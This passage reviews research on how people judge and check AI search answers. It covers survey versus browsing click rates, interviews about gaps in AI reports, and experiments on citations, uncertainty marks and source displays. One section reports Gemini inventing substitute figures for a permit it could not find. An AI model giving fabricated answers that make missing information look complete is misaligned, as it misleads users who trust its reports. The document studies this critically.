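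The pattern was clearer for comfort with AI tools. People who were more comfortable made about 0.14 fewer clicks per search when Overviews were visible and 0.01 fewer when they were hidden, and the difference between these two gaps was statistically significant. But comfort isn't the same as trust, since someone may be at ease with a chatbot because they use it every day and still doubt much of what it writes.

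The records are also an imperfect test of the theory because they include clicks on ordinary results. Someone who trusts an Overview may skip the ordinary results but open the sources it cites. Agarwal and Sen's records would then show fewer clicks for that person, who could still honestly report clicking the links in AI answers more often than other people do.

### Why surveys and records disagree

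A third of people surveyed said they click "always or often", but the browsing records show clicks on only 1% of visits. Part of the gap arises because the survey gives every person equal weight, while the browsing records give more weight to people who search a lot.

In a hypothetical group of ten people, three see five Overviews each in a month and open a source from two of the five, which they might reasonably call "often". The other seven see 85 Overviews each and never open a source. In a survey, 30% would say they often click. The browsing records would show 6 clicks in 610 Overviews, or 1%.

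Pew's data suggest that this can explain only part of the gap. The 522 or so people who saw an Overview did so in 12,593 different searches, an average of 24 each. If each search counts as one visit, a 1% click rate comes to about 126 clicks. Even if every click came from a different person, only about a quarter of these people would have opened a source that month. Repeat visits and rounding could raise this share to a third or more, but someone who clicks once in a month after seeing 24 Overviews is hardly opening sources "often".

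Memory probably accounts for some of the rest. People are more likely to remember an evening spent reading about a diagnosis than the dozens of times they looked up an actor's age. When asked how often they click, people may think only of the searches that mattered to them, so their answer could be accurate for those but far too high overall. Some people may also exaggerate because checking sources sounds responsible.

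The two studies also covered different people and products. Pew recorded American adults using Google, while the Reuters Institute surveyed people in six countries about AI answers in search more generally. A German or Japanese version of the Google page, or a different search engine, may display its links more prominently.

Recorded rates also depend heavily on method. When an Overview was visible, Agarwal and Sen recorded an outside click on 28% of searches, while Pew recorded a click on a result or a cited source on about 9% of visits. Agarwal and Sen recruited active desktop users and counted clicks as they happened. Pew counted each visit to a results page separately, considered only the next page the person opened, and had to match that page to links collected weeks later. An analysis by the research firm SparkToro, cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing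 the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, found that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. That would leave 32% with a click, much closer to Agarwal and Sen's figures.

Pew's 1% may therefore be too low, but the true figure would have to be at least 30 times as high to match what people say about themselves. Researchers could narrow the gap by asking the survey question of the same people whose browsing they record, and by asking about particular searches soon after they happen.

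## Interviews: how users judge a report and why they suspect gaps

Browsing records can show that someone searched again after reading an AI answer, but not whether they thought the answer was incomplete. To find that out, researchers have to ask people or listen to them talk as they read. In these studies, people complained about missing material roughly as often as they did about errors.

### Experts compare AI answers with Google

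Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, watched 21 people look for information with an AI tool and with Google. All had a PhD or were studying for one, in fields such as healthcare, AI and meteorology. Seven used Perplexity, seven Copilot and seven YouChat, the chat search from You.com. In a 90-minute video call, each participant asked the AI tool and then Google technical questions from their own field, commenting aloud on the results. They then did the same with debate questions such as "Why should zoos exist?", some that fitted an opinion they had stated and some that went against it.

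The researchers sorted the complaints into 16 kinds. The most common were:

| Complaint | Participants who raised it (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Too little detail | 21 |
| Citations that don't support the text | 21 |
| Missing viewpoints on debated questions | 19 |
| Selective use of what the sources contain | 19 |
| Too few sources | 19 |
| Statements without citations | 18 |
| No way to choose or filter the sources | 17 |
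| Context of the question lost or assumed | 17 |
| Overconfident wording | 16 |

The complaints about detail often concerned missing evidence. One participant wanted figures to back up the claims, and another said that several Google searches gave a more considered answer.

Some complaints about selective answers are better supported because the participants had checked the answer against its source. One participant found that the source gave arguments on both sides, but the answer had used only those that suited the question. By contrast, another participant had seen no evidence for the other side and could only say that some might exist.

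Being aware of a cue evidently doesn't stop people from relying on it. Confident wording persuaded people even when they disliked it. One participant said, "I feel convinced without even looking at the source", but began to doubt the answer after looking. Another complained that the tool's citations seemed meant to make it look legitimate, but said of them, "I don't verify it".

Participants opened about one source per question in the AI tools and about four results on Google. The AI tools cited three sources on average, so participants had fewer to open. The researchers had encouraged people to click, so these figures are probably higher than in everyday use.

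When using the AI tools, participants opened an average of 1.72 sources if a debate question went against their opinion and 0.48 if it agreed with it. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text swaps some of them.) The answers often took the side implied by the question, so people checked least when the answer was likely to agree with them. This also made them least likely to find the other side's arguments in those cases, even if a cited page contained them.

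Narayanan Venkit and colleagues based the DeepTRACE audit on participants' complaints, but they left the completeness of answers to future work, even though every participant had complained about missing detail.

### Missing papers and databases

Users of literature tools often have a more specific idea of what a report lacks. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested CoSLR, an AI system that helps researchers do systematic reviews, which aim to find all the relevant studies on a question. The system makes users approve the search strategy, the selection of papers and the final report. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes.

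In the written comments, one person asked the developers to "Add more data sources like IEEE", a major publisher of engineering research. A user who knows that IEEE publishes much of the work in their field can predict that a search without it will miss some papers, even if they can't name one. Other users mentioned missing papers or imprecise search terms, or wanted clearer links between the report and the papers behind it.

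The 63 participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted CoSLR's summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two gave a high rating, 22 chose the middle and 19 gave a low rating. Islam and colleagues don't report whether the people who asked for more papers also had low trust. Nobody completed a full review, so the ratings are first impressions, and the participants had little chance to find out what the system had missed.

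Singh and colleagues read 383 neutral or negative comments on Ai2 Scholar QA from people who were using it for their own questions. Requests for more detail were the most common, followed by complaints about incorrect or missing references. One user pointed out that a report had analysed only one model, "but there are more". Another objected that the papers didn't come from top journals, and a third noticed that a source cited for a statement about rats was about rabbits.

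Only the first of these three complaints shows an omission, and the user had to know about the other models to notice it. A newcomer to the subject could have read the same report and given it a thumbs up. Users gave a thumbs up in 85% of the 2,433 ratings that Singh and colleagues collected, but this is weak evidence that the reports were complete.

An AI summary placed above the documents it summarises should make omissions easier to notice. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 30 social scientists and students searched an academic database with and without an AI summary of the top five results. Fifteen preferred searching with the summaries, eight preferred searching without them and seven had no preference. Five of the eight had concerns about trust or accuracy. One said the summary felt redundant because it would need checking anyway.

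The researchers separately checked ten summaries by the same AI model and labelled five as fully correct. Two of the others left out one or more of the five search results. In the reasons that Schott and colleagues quote, no participant mentions a missing result, although participants could have compared the summary with the list below it. But the check used different searches, so the participants may not have seen a summary with this fault.

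Some of the participants' suggestions would make coverage easier to judge. One wanted to ask the summary "does it mention this?", and another wanted similar results grouped, with the number in each group. Six asked for more information about the sources, such as their date, population or study design.

### Journalists who treat gaps as faults to fix

People can encounter a gap in an AI tool's sources without thinking of it as an omission. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*. Nine described problems with AI in their own research and writing, including invented facts, incomplete searches and summaries that lacked important context.

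A journalist in China asked an AI tool for information in Arabic about a foundation in the Middle East, and it found none. It also couldn't read articles on WeChat's public accounts, where many Chinese companies publish their announcements. When she researched a subject she had covered before, the tool returned only her own earlier articles.

The participants mostly saw such problems as matters of accuracy or of skill in using the tool. They checked original documents, gave the AI more context, reworded their instructions or did the work themselves. When they discussed AI that adapts news for the public, many worried that audiences would see too narrow a range of information. Yu and colleagues think visibility may explain why people rarely raise this worry about their own research tools. An editor can see a stereotype in an AI-generated picture but can't tell from a text which sources the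 AI never found.

The researchers also tested GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3 on four research tasks. One was to find when a German factory's groundwater permit expires and how much water the factory may take. An investigation by the news organisation CORRECTIV found that the permit runs until 2042 and allows 1.3 million cubic metres a year. GPT-6 and Claude replied that they couldn't find the figures. Gemini answered 2040 and 450,000 cubic metres. When the researchers supplied the web address of CORRECTIV's article, all three answered correctly.

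Yu and colleagues describe substitute answers like Gemini's as "making exclusion appear as completeness". Gemini's users had an answer to every part of the question, so they had no obvious reason to look further. GPT-6 and Claude had the same gap, but their users knew that something was missing.

Another question asked for a supplementary estimate of deaths from heat waves in northern China. All three systems found the right study and reported its main findings, but none gave the supplementary figure of 1,308 deaths, which was higher than the main estimate of 1,036. A reader who had asked more generally about these deaths could have received the lower figure with a correct citation and never learned of the other.

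The four tasks show how such omissions happen but don't measure how often they do. The researchers didn't run the same questions through an ordinary search engine, so the tests can't show whether AI tools miss more than Google does. One participant thought AI could widen the range of sources, because journalists tend to go back to the same experts.

A further test suggests why a familiar story can look complete even when facts are missing. Four AI models adapted 12 news articles for different audiences, producing 480 short versions. No omission removed the main idea, but the versions kept on average only 71% to 80%, depending on the model, of the facts that a researcher and a journalist considered essential. One version of an article about turning empty buildings into affordable housing did not mention that safety requirements would still apply. Someone who knew the outline of the policy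 would still have recognised it.

### The cues people use

Across the interviews, people judged a report partly by its text and partly by signs of how the AI produced it. The table shows what each cue can reveal about accuracy, coverage and impartiality.

| Cue | Accuracy | Coverage | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with what the reader knows | Useful for facts the reader knows well | Little use | Can mislead, because a slanted report may match the reader's opinion |
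| A known paper is absent | No use | Reveals a definite gap | Useful only if the missing papers favour one side |
| Recognisable outlets | Some use, if the page supports the text | Little use | Depends on the range of outlets |
| Number and variety of sources | Little use by itself | Some use, if the sources are independent | Some use, if they represent different positions |
| Confident or cautious tone | Weak | No use | Weak |
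| Visible search steps | Little use | Some use, if they show where the system searched | Little use |

Looking for a known paper is the most direct of these tests of coverage, but it is better at revealing a gap than at ruling one out. Suppose a reader knows three important papers on a subject, and a report has a 50% chance of including each important paper. All three will appear in one report in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the chance is 80%, all three will appear about half the time, even though reports will miss a fifth of the important papers on average. The test is even weaker when the reader knows only famous papers, as is often the case, because an AI system is most likely to find those.

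Readers can be reassured by recognisable sources without learning much about the report itself. Members of the public interviewed about AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) named mainstream news organisations, government websites and academic papers as credible sources. One participant in the 2024 study dismissed a LinkedIn post cited in answer to a scientific question. Dismissing the post was sensible, but a report that cites only respected journals can still leave out half the evidence.

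A long list of sources can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. Twelve of the 21 experts noticed that different citations led to the same or very similar content. Thirteen complained that the tools listed sources the answers never cited, which made the answers look better researched than they were. Yet those unused sources can help a reader find omissions. One participant spotted an uncited article in the list and thought it more reliable than the ones the tool had used.

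Scholar QA displays running counts of papers and passages, which may suggest a thorough search but don't show which databases it searched or why it rejected a paper. Researchers in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025) wanted that sort of explanation, and one asked "why and where this paper fits in the research area". Links can also give an impression of effort. A participant in *When Should I Trust This?* said a link makes it seem as if the system "actually went in and did research".

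A newcomer can't use these cues to work out what a report should have contained. Some people suspect gaps anyway because of what they believe about AI in general. One researcher interviewed for *HiPaper* (2026), which describes a tool for sorting academic papers, said that AI "may have certain preferences and overlook some important information". A suspicion like this applies equally to complete and incomplete reports, so it can't help the researcher tell them apart.

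### From suspicion to a new search

Noticing a gap doesn't always lead people to fill it. Participants in the 2024 study searched Google after each AI answer because the researchers had told them to, so it's unclear how many would have done so on their own. Rating Scholar QA poorly or requesting another database takes seconds and doesn't change the report. In the academic search study, people reworded their queries an average of 4.3 times per task with summaries and 4.7 times without. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so there is no sign that doubts about the summaries led to extra searching.

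The clearest example of a user running a new search is the journalist who looked through WeChat accounts herself. She knew that companies published announcements there and that her AI tool couldn't read them. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), five participants made more general checks, comparing AI output with original publications or other tools. One of them had stopped using AI to find literature after finding too many invented sources.

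These few accounts suggest that people are more likely to search again when they can name what is missing or where to find it. A person with only a vague suspicion has no obvious search to run and may reword the question instead. Rewording can help if the AI misunderstood the question, but it won't bring up a page the AI can't reach.

### Checking less as a system becomes familiar

Suspicion can also fade with use. In *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023), ten intelligence analysts and two government decision-makers tried SmartBook, a research system that used news articles to write reports on events such as the war in Ukraine. The analysts at first examined its sources closely, including whether they were authentic and whether the report represented their context correctly. They relied less on these checks as they got to know the system.

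Afterwards, eight of the ten analysts agreed that the information was accurate and reliable. Three saw no need for further research before trusting it, while three others did. Two said their trust would depend on how much harm a mistake could do, which fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes.

The analysts' growing confidence may not have been justified. In an automated check of the summaries, citations fully supported only 69.2% of the sentences, and 64.7% of the citations were relevant. These figures come from a much older system and an imperfect automated judge, but they are no evidence that analysts could safely ignore the sources.

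In an editing test, a different analyst revised 94 of SmartBook's summaries to a professional standard. The analyst deleted less than 2.5% of the text and spent most of the effort adding evidence. By this analyst's standards, the summaries' main fault was missing material, so readers who checked SmartBook only for errors could have rated it too highly.

Trust doesn't always grow with experience. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 11 of 15 participants found they had to keep re-establishing their trust in AI tools by verifying the output. The participants were researchers who would have to answer for any mistakes, whereas the SmartBook analysts were trying out a prototype. The studies also took place several years apart and used different tools, so it's unclear whether the difference in trust came from the people, the task or the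 technology.

### Limits of the interviews

Most of these studies involved 10 to 30 people, many of them researchers or other professionals, so their percentages don't apply to the general public. Experts can notice missing papers that others wouldn't, so the studies may overstate how often ordinary readers suspect a gap. People who volunteer comments on a tool may also be unusually pleased or annoyed.

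The interview setting also affects the complaints. People who have agreed to comment aloud for 90 minutes will look for things to comment on, and seeing Google's results for the same question makes gaps in an AI answer more obvious. All 21 participants complained about missing detail at some point, but that doesn't mean every answer lacked something important.

Researchers seldom checked whether reports had left out what people suspected. One exception is the complaint about one-sided answers. In an automated check of the three tools in the 2024 study, between 50% and 80% of the answers to debate questions were one-sided. But nobody listed what the answers to the experts' technical questions should have contained. Some participants who wanted more detail may have lacked a finding that would have changed their conclusion, while others may just have wanted a longer answer.

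Researchers could separate these cases by having experts list the essential findings before seeing a report. Other readers would then read the report and say what they think is missing. Comparing their answers with the list would show how many real omissions they noticed and how often they suspected a gap where there was none.

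## Experiments on adding citations: effects on trust and reliance

Interviews show that links reassure some readers, but not how much of a reader's trust comes from the links and how much from the text. An experiment can separate the two by showing some people an answer with citations and others the same answer without them. The results seem to conflict. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises them as showing that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can also increase trust when support is weak. The apparent conflict comes mainly from three 2024 experiments, which used different kinds of links and measured different things.

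### References in Google's AI answers

The largest of the three experiments, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), had 4,927 participants. They were US adults recruited through Prolific to resemble the US population, although only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults. Everyone read Google's AI answers to the same nine queries. Five were policy questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime, and the other four were ordinary searches, such as "how often do adults need vaccines".

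Li and Aral randomly assigned each person to one of six versions, which presented identically worded answers in different ways. Participants rated how far they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged the five into a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend.

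The table shows how each version compared with a plain AI answer, in points on the seven-point scale:

| Version | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Same text presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with clickable references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with uncertain text highlighted | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with the share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
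| AI answer after an explanation of how the system works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

References raised trust slightly, by 0.09 points, or about 0.07 of a standard deviation. The average would rise by the same amount if one answer in eleven gained a full point.

The main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people, which exaggerates its precision. Li and Aral also ran a test that avoids this problem by shuffling people between the groups 500 times. A difference in trust as large as the one for references came up in 3% of the shuffles, so the effect of references is unlikely to be due to chance. A difference as large as the one between AI and ordinary search came up in 27%, so there is no good evidence that people trusted an answer less when they believed it came from AI, although they were less willing to share it.

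The trust score includes ratings of completeness and impartiality, but the published effects are for the average of all five ratings, so they don't show whether references made the answers seem more complete or less biased. The bias ratings were also only loosely related to the others. Li and Aral's model, which assumed a single underlying level of trust, accounted for 83% to 90% of the variation in the accuracy ratings, depending on the query, but only 17% to 32% of the variation in the bias ratings. People could evidently consider an answer accurate and still suspect it of bias.

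To test whether the quality of the references mattered, the researchers replaced one link in seven of the answers. The new link was broken in five of them and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. A faulty link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which wasn't statistically significant. People spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but even there a faulty link made no measurable difference.

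Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. However, they replaced only one link per answer and left the text unchanged, so participants who still trusted the answer weren't necessarily making a mistake. The estimate for irrelevant links is also too imprecise to rule out a fall in trust of a tenth of a point, which would cancel the entire increase from having references.

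The answer about inflation is more worrying. Google's text listed ways of fighting *deflation*, such as higher government spending and lower taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who noticed the title had reason to doubt the answer, yet this was one of only three queries out of nine for which the references significantly raised trust.

People shown references spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made about 0.3 more clicks. Li and Aral also found that people with more trust in the answers clicked more, but trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in clicks. This correlation is poor evidence about whether people check answers, because most of the answers in that analysis had no links to open and the researchers counted every click on the page, including those on the rating scales.

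### Relevant and random citations

In a March 2024 experiment by Ding and colleagues, 303 people recruited through Prolific each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own on a website the researchers had built. Participants saw answers of up to three sentences with zero, one or five citations, and rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10.

A separate program searched Google for pages related to ChatGPT's answer and attached the top results as citations. For some participants, it instead attached web addresses it had found for other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about cooking. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to point at the number to see the web address.

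Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't support the prediction that more citations increase trust.

In a regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 points. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but a gain this small could be due to chance.

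The 0.27-point gap is hard to explain, because random citations looked exactly like relevant ones until participants pointed at them. Participants did this for only about 10% of the answers with citations, so those answers would have had to score nearly three points lower to reduce the average by 0.27. Answers with random citations that participants had checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Much of the gap probably reflects chance differences between the people in the two groups. If so, random citations raised trust about as much as relevant ones when nobody checked them.

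Participants checked the citations of 193 out of 1,976 answers, and they tended to trust those answers less. This correlation fits the theory that people don't check answers they trust, but it doesn't establish the cause. Doubt may have led people to check, the web address may have made them doubt the answer, or some questions may have prompted both doubt and checking.

People who checked random citations trusted the answers no more than people who saw no citations did (7.55 compared with 7.73, not a significant difference). A random citation may therefore stop increasing trust once someone checks it. The evidence is thin, because only some of the 193 checked answers had random citations. The comparison is also between people who chose to check and everyone who saw no citations.

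Seeing an irrelevant address didn't measurably lower people's trust in the answers that followed. They may have blamed the citation rather than the chatbot, or seen the address without noticing that it was irrelevant.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Neither experiment compared right answers with wrong ones, so neither can show whether citations lead to over-reliance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) designed their study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, to measure over-reliance.

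The researchers first asked 16 people to think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine. Sources sometimes helped. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, which the participant discovered only by checking the sources. Across both rounds, participants checked sources in 30 tasks but still submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of them.

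The researchers registered the design and analysis of their main experiment in advance and ran it in August 2024. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time, helped them. Its response was a single sentence, accompanied by an explanation, three links, both or neither. All the links led to real, relevant pages. Participants could open them but weren't allowed to search the web themselves.

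The first two columns of figures show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The others show how many questions they would get right overall, in per cent:

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy, Theta right 50% of the time | Overall accuracy, Theta right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 | 62.7 |
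| With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| With both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 | 74.2 |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. When sources were added to a bare answer, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but the rise for right answers wasn't significant on its own. So the evidence that sources reduce under-reliance (rejecting right answers) is weaker than the evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

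Most AI reports with citations also explain their answers, so the last row is closest to everyday use. People in that condition accepted 77% of the wrong answers, about as many as when they had neither an explanation nor a source. The sources did little more than offset the over-reliance that the explanation added.

The last column is a projection for a better system, assuming that people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Sources alone gave the best results when Theta was right half the time. With a system that is right 90% of the time, people would do better with both, because accepting right answers matters more when there are more of them. But people who knew that a system was usually right would probably accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones.

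The choice of questions also affected the results. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer correctly, and Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. This explains why people accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer. It may also have made the sources unusually useful, because participants' intuition so often misled them.

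Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that offered links. People opened links in 26% of those tasks, and took about twice as long when they did.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 20% for those given no sources.

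Checking also seems to explain only part of the benefit of sources, since nearly half of the overall improvement on Theta's wrong answers came from tasks in which nobody opened a link. People may have skipped the links more often when they already knew the answer, or seeing a source may have made them think harder. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%, compared with 83% when it was consistent). For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil said "yes" but gave the country's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Kim and colleagues didn't assign these contradictions at random, and only three of the questions had them, so differences between the questions may account for part of the difference in acceptance.

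### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The three experiments asked different questions about citations:

| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,927 | 303 | 308 |
| Questions | Nine fixed queries, mostly on public policy | Participants' own | Factual questions with one right answer |
| Faulty citations | One broken or irrelevant link in some answers | Web addresses from other people's questions | None |
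| Access to sources | Clickable links | Web address visible on pointing | Clickable links |
| Main measure | Average of five ratings | One trust rating | Whether people accepted the answer |

Ratings and decisions can move in opposite directions, as they did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. When a one-sentence answer was wrong, adding sources raised people's rating of how well it was justified from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. Their confidence in their own final answer also rose, from 4.9 to 5.4, but the share of these wrong answers they accepted fell by ten percentage points. From the ratings alone, the researchers might have concluded that sources made wrong answers more convincing.

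Sources had less effect on ratings when the answer already included an explanation. For wrong answers with an explanation, the justification rating stayed at about 5.5 with or without sources. This may partly explain why Li and Aral found such a small effect, since their participants read answers of two or three paragraphs.

The quality of the links matters too. In the experiment with Theta, someone who opened a link would usually find accurate information on the question. A random or broken link can't help anyone correct a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues warn that such links presumably wouldn't have the benefit they found, and could even do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested unrelated links with right and wrong answers, but with only six participants.

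Even a good link is less useful when the question is contested. A reader can check whether two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with one table of populations. Checking one source is much less likely to reveal an error in an answer about whether gun control reduces crime, because no single page settles that question.

People who checked sources also gave lower ratings with Theta, where the cause is easier to work out. For wrong answers, people who opened a source rated the justification 0.8 points lower than people who didn't, compared with only 0.25 points lower for right answers. People opened sources about equally often for right and wrong answers, so their initial doubts don't seem to have depended on whether Theta was right. The larger gap for wrong answers suggests that what people found in the sources lowered their ratings. This may also explain some of the link between checking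 and distrust in Ding and colleagues' data.

In all three experiments, citations made people rate answers more highly on average, and most of the time nobody checked the source. Only Kim and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers, and citations lowered that rate. But their result supports citations as a safeguard only when the sources are real, relevant and able to settle the question, and even then people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

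### Later results

*When Should I Trust This?* reports the main contrary result, from an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a physics problem, plant care or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The screenshot had source icons below the answer, a label for the AI's confidence, both or neither. Answers with source icons alone didn't get significantly higher ratings for trust or accuracy than answers with neither.

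Participants couldn't open the sources because they saw only a screenshot. If citations raise trust partly by letting people check them, icons in a screenshot should have less effect than working links. The experiment may also have been too small to detect the effect. Only about 1,040 participants saw either source icons alone or a plain answer, and each rated one answer, so the experiment would probably have missed a difference as small as the one Li and Aral found.

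The participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63, even though the wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the icons and labels no longer significantly affected trust.

The results of two smaller studies from 2026 are closer to those of the earlier experiments. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that analyse website visit data. The chatbots' citations linked figures to the calculations behind them instead of to web pages. For example, pointing at the claim that 31.3% of users abandoned their shopping carts showed that 67.3% had added an item and 36% had reached the checkout.

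The researchers ran two experiments with 90 people each. Participants rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate. This agrees with the Theta results, although participants here gave ratings instead of making decisions. Ratings can evidently reflect accuracy too, at least when the citation shows how the system reached its figure.

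In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the participants trust the answers more, but they felt no need to check the sources. When they did check facts, they often used the same sources as Copilot. Such a check can show whether Copilot misreported a source, but not whether it missed a better one.

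### Marking uncertain statements

Besides citing evidence, an AI system can mark statements it is less sure of. Li and Aral tested this with coloured highlighting. Green meant Google had found similar content online, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers chose the passages themselves and marked a claim in orange only if they had found conflicting evidence online.

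Answers with highlighting scored 0.16 points lower for trust than plain ones. Participants saw some answers with both colours and some with only the orange, and the orange-only answers scored 0.34 points lower than the others. If people saw the two kinds about equally often, the separate effects were roughly:

Both colours: −0.16 + 0.34 ÷ 2 ≈ 0

Orange only: −0.16 − 0.34 ÷ 2 ≈ −0.33

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but these figures suggest that nearly all of the fall came from answers with only orange marks. Some of that fall may have been justified, because there was conflicting evidence for the orange claims. But the highlighted answers had no links, so participants had a reason to doubt the claims and no source to check. Participants who saw highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each answer than those who saw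 the plain version.

Confidence labels can mislead people if they don't match the system's accuracy. In the screenshot experiment, the researchers labelled answers as high or low confidence regardless of whether the answers were right. A high-confidence label raised the accuracy rating by 0.15 points out of 5, about as much as a correct answer did. Interviewees in the same study also disagreed about what confidence meant. One assumed that a very confident system had already verified its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

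Marking uncertainty is more useful if it leads people to check wrong answers more often than right ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks at different levels of detail. When the system showed its uncertainty about relations, people clicked links for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. They also searched the web more when the AI was wrong. When the system marked uncertainty on individual tokens, or didn't mark it at all, how often people checked didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

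## Experiments on source display: previews, side panels and highlighted passages

Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link, although every link led to a relevant page. If the effort of checking deterred them, more people should check when a source appears beside the text or opens with the relevant sentence already highlighted. But readers also need to catch more wrong statements without rejecting more correct ones, and a display that saves time could make them worse at telling the two apart.

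### Four ways to show the same sources

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people question a chatbot about a policy debate and write a short essay on it. The debates concerned universal health care, stricter regulation of social media and gene editing in humans. A control group saw no sources. Four other groups saw each source's title, website and a snippet of its text, in one of these displays:

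- a collapsible list, which opened when the reader clicked a button above the answer;
- a hover card, which appeared when the reader pointed at a citation;
- a footer, which was always visible below the answer;
- a side panel, which was always visible and kept each source level with its citation.

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested the same four displays on 372 people, without the control group. These participants first watched a video on how to inspect the sources, and their essays had to cite at least four sources.

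The two samples appear to be separate. The 2025 participants were 43.6 years old on average and earned $3 for about 18 minutes, while the 2026 participants were 44.9 on average and earned $4 for about 23 minutes. He and Liu balanced the 2025 sample by gender and political views, and added age and ethnicity for the 2026 sample. Both groups came from Prolific, so some people could have taken part twice. The experiments also used the same topics, displays and AI model, so any quirk in these would affect both.

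The table gives averages per person:

| Display | Hovers over source cards, 2025 | Hovers over source cards, 2026 | Sources opened, 2026 | Seconds spent reading sources, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 3.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Hover card | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Footer | 26.7 | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Side panel | 24.0 | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 |

Cards that were always visible got four to seven times as many hovers as the others. This is weak evidence that people read them, because the 2025 experiment counted each continuous hover once, so someone who moved the pointer across the side panel on the way to something else could add several.

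Clicks were rare in 2025, ranging from 0.32 per person with hover cards to 0.85 with the collapsible list. In 2026, people again opened the fewest sources with hover cards and the most with the collapsible list. A hover card shows where a link leads, so readers have less reason to click. When the collapsible list is closed, clicking a citation may be the quickest way to identify the source, so some of the extra clicks were probably made for that reason rather than to check a claim.

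The task may matter more than the display. With the same display, people clicked about four to five times as often in 2026, when they had watched the video and needed citations for their essays. Within each experiment, the most-clicked display got only about three to four times as many clicks as the least-clicked one. He and Liu didn't randomly assign people to the two tasks, so this comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people check more when they have something to gain.

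People also cited sources they hadn't opened. With hover cards, writers averaged 5.4 citations per essay but opened a source only 1.2 times. For about four in five citations, they had seen a snippet at most. Whichever display they used, people who opened a source spent about 15 to 20 seconds on it, long enough to find a sentence but not to read an article.

### Ratings, opinions and essays

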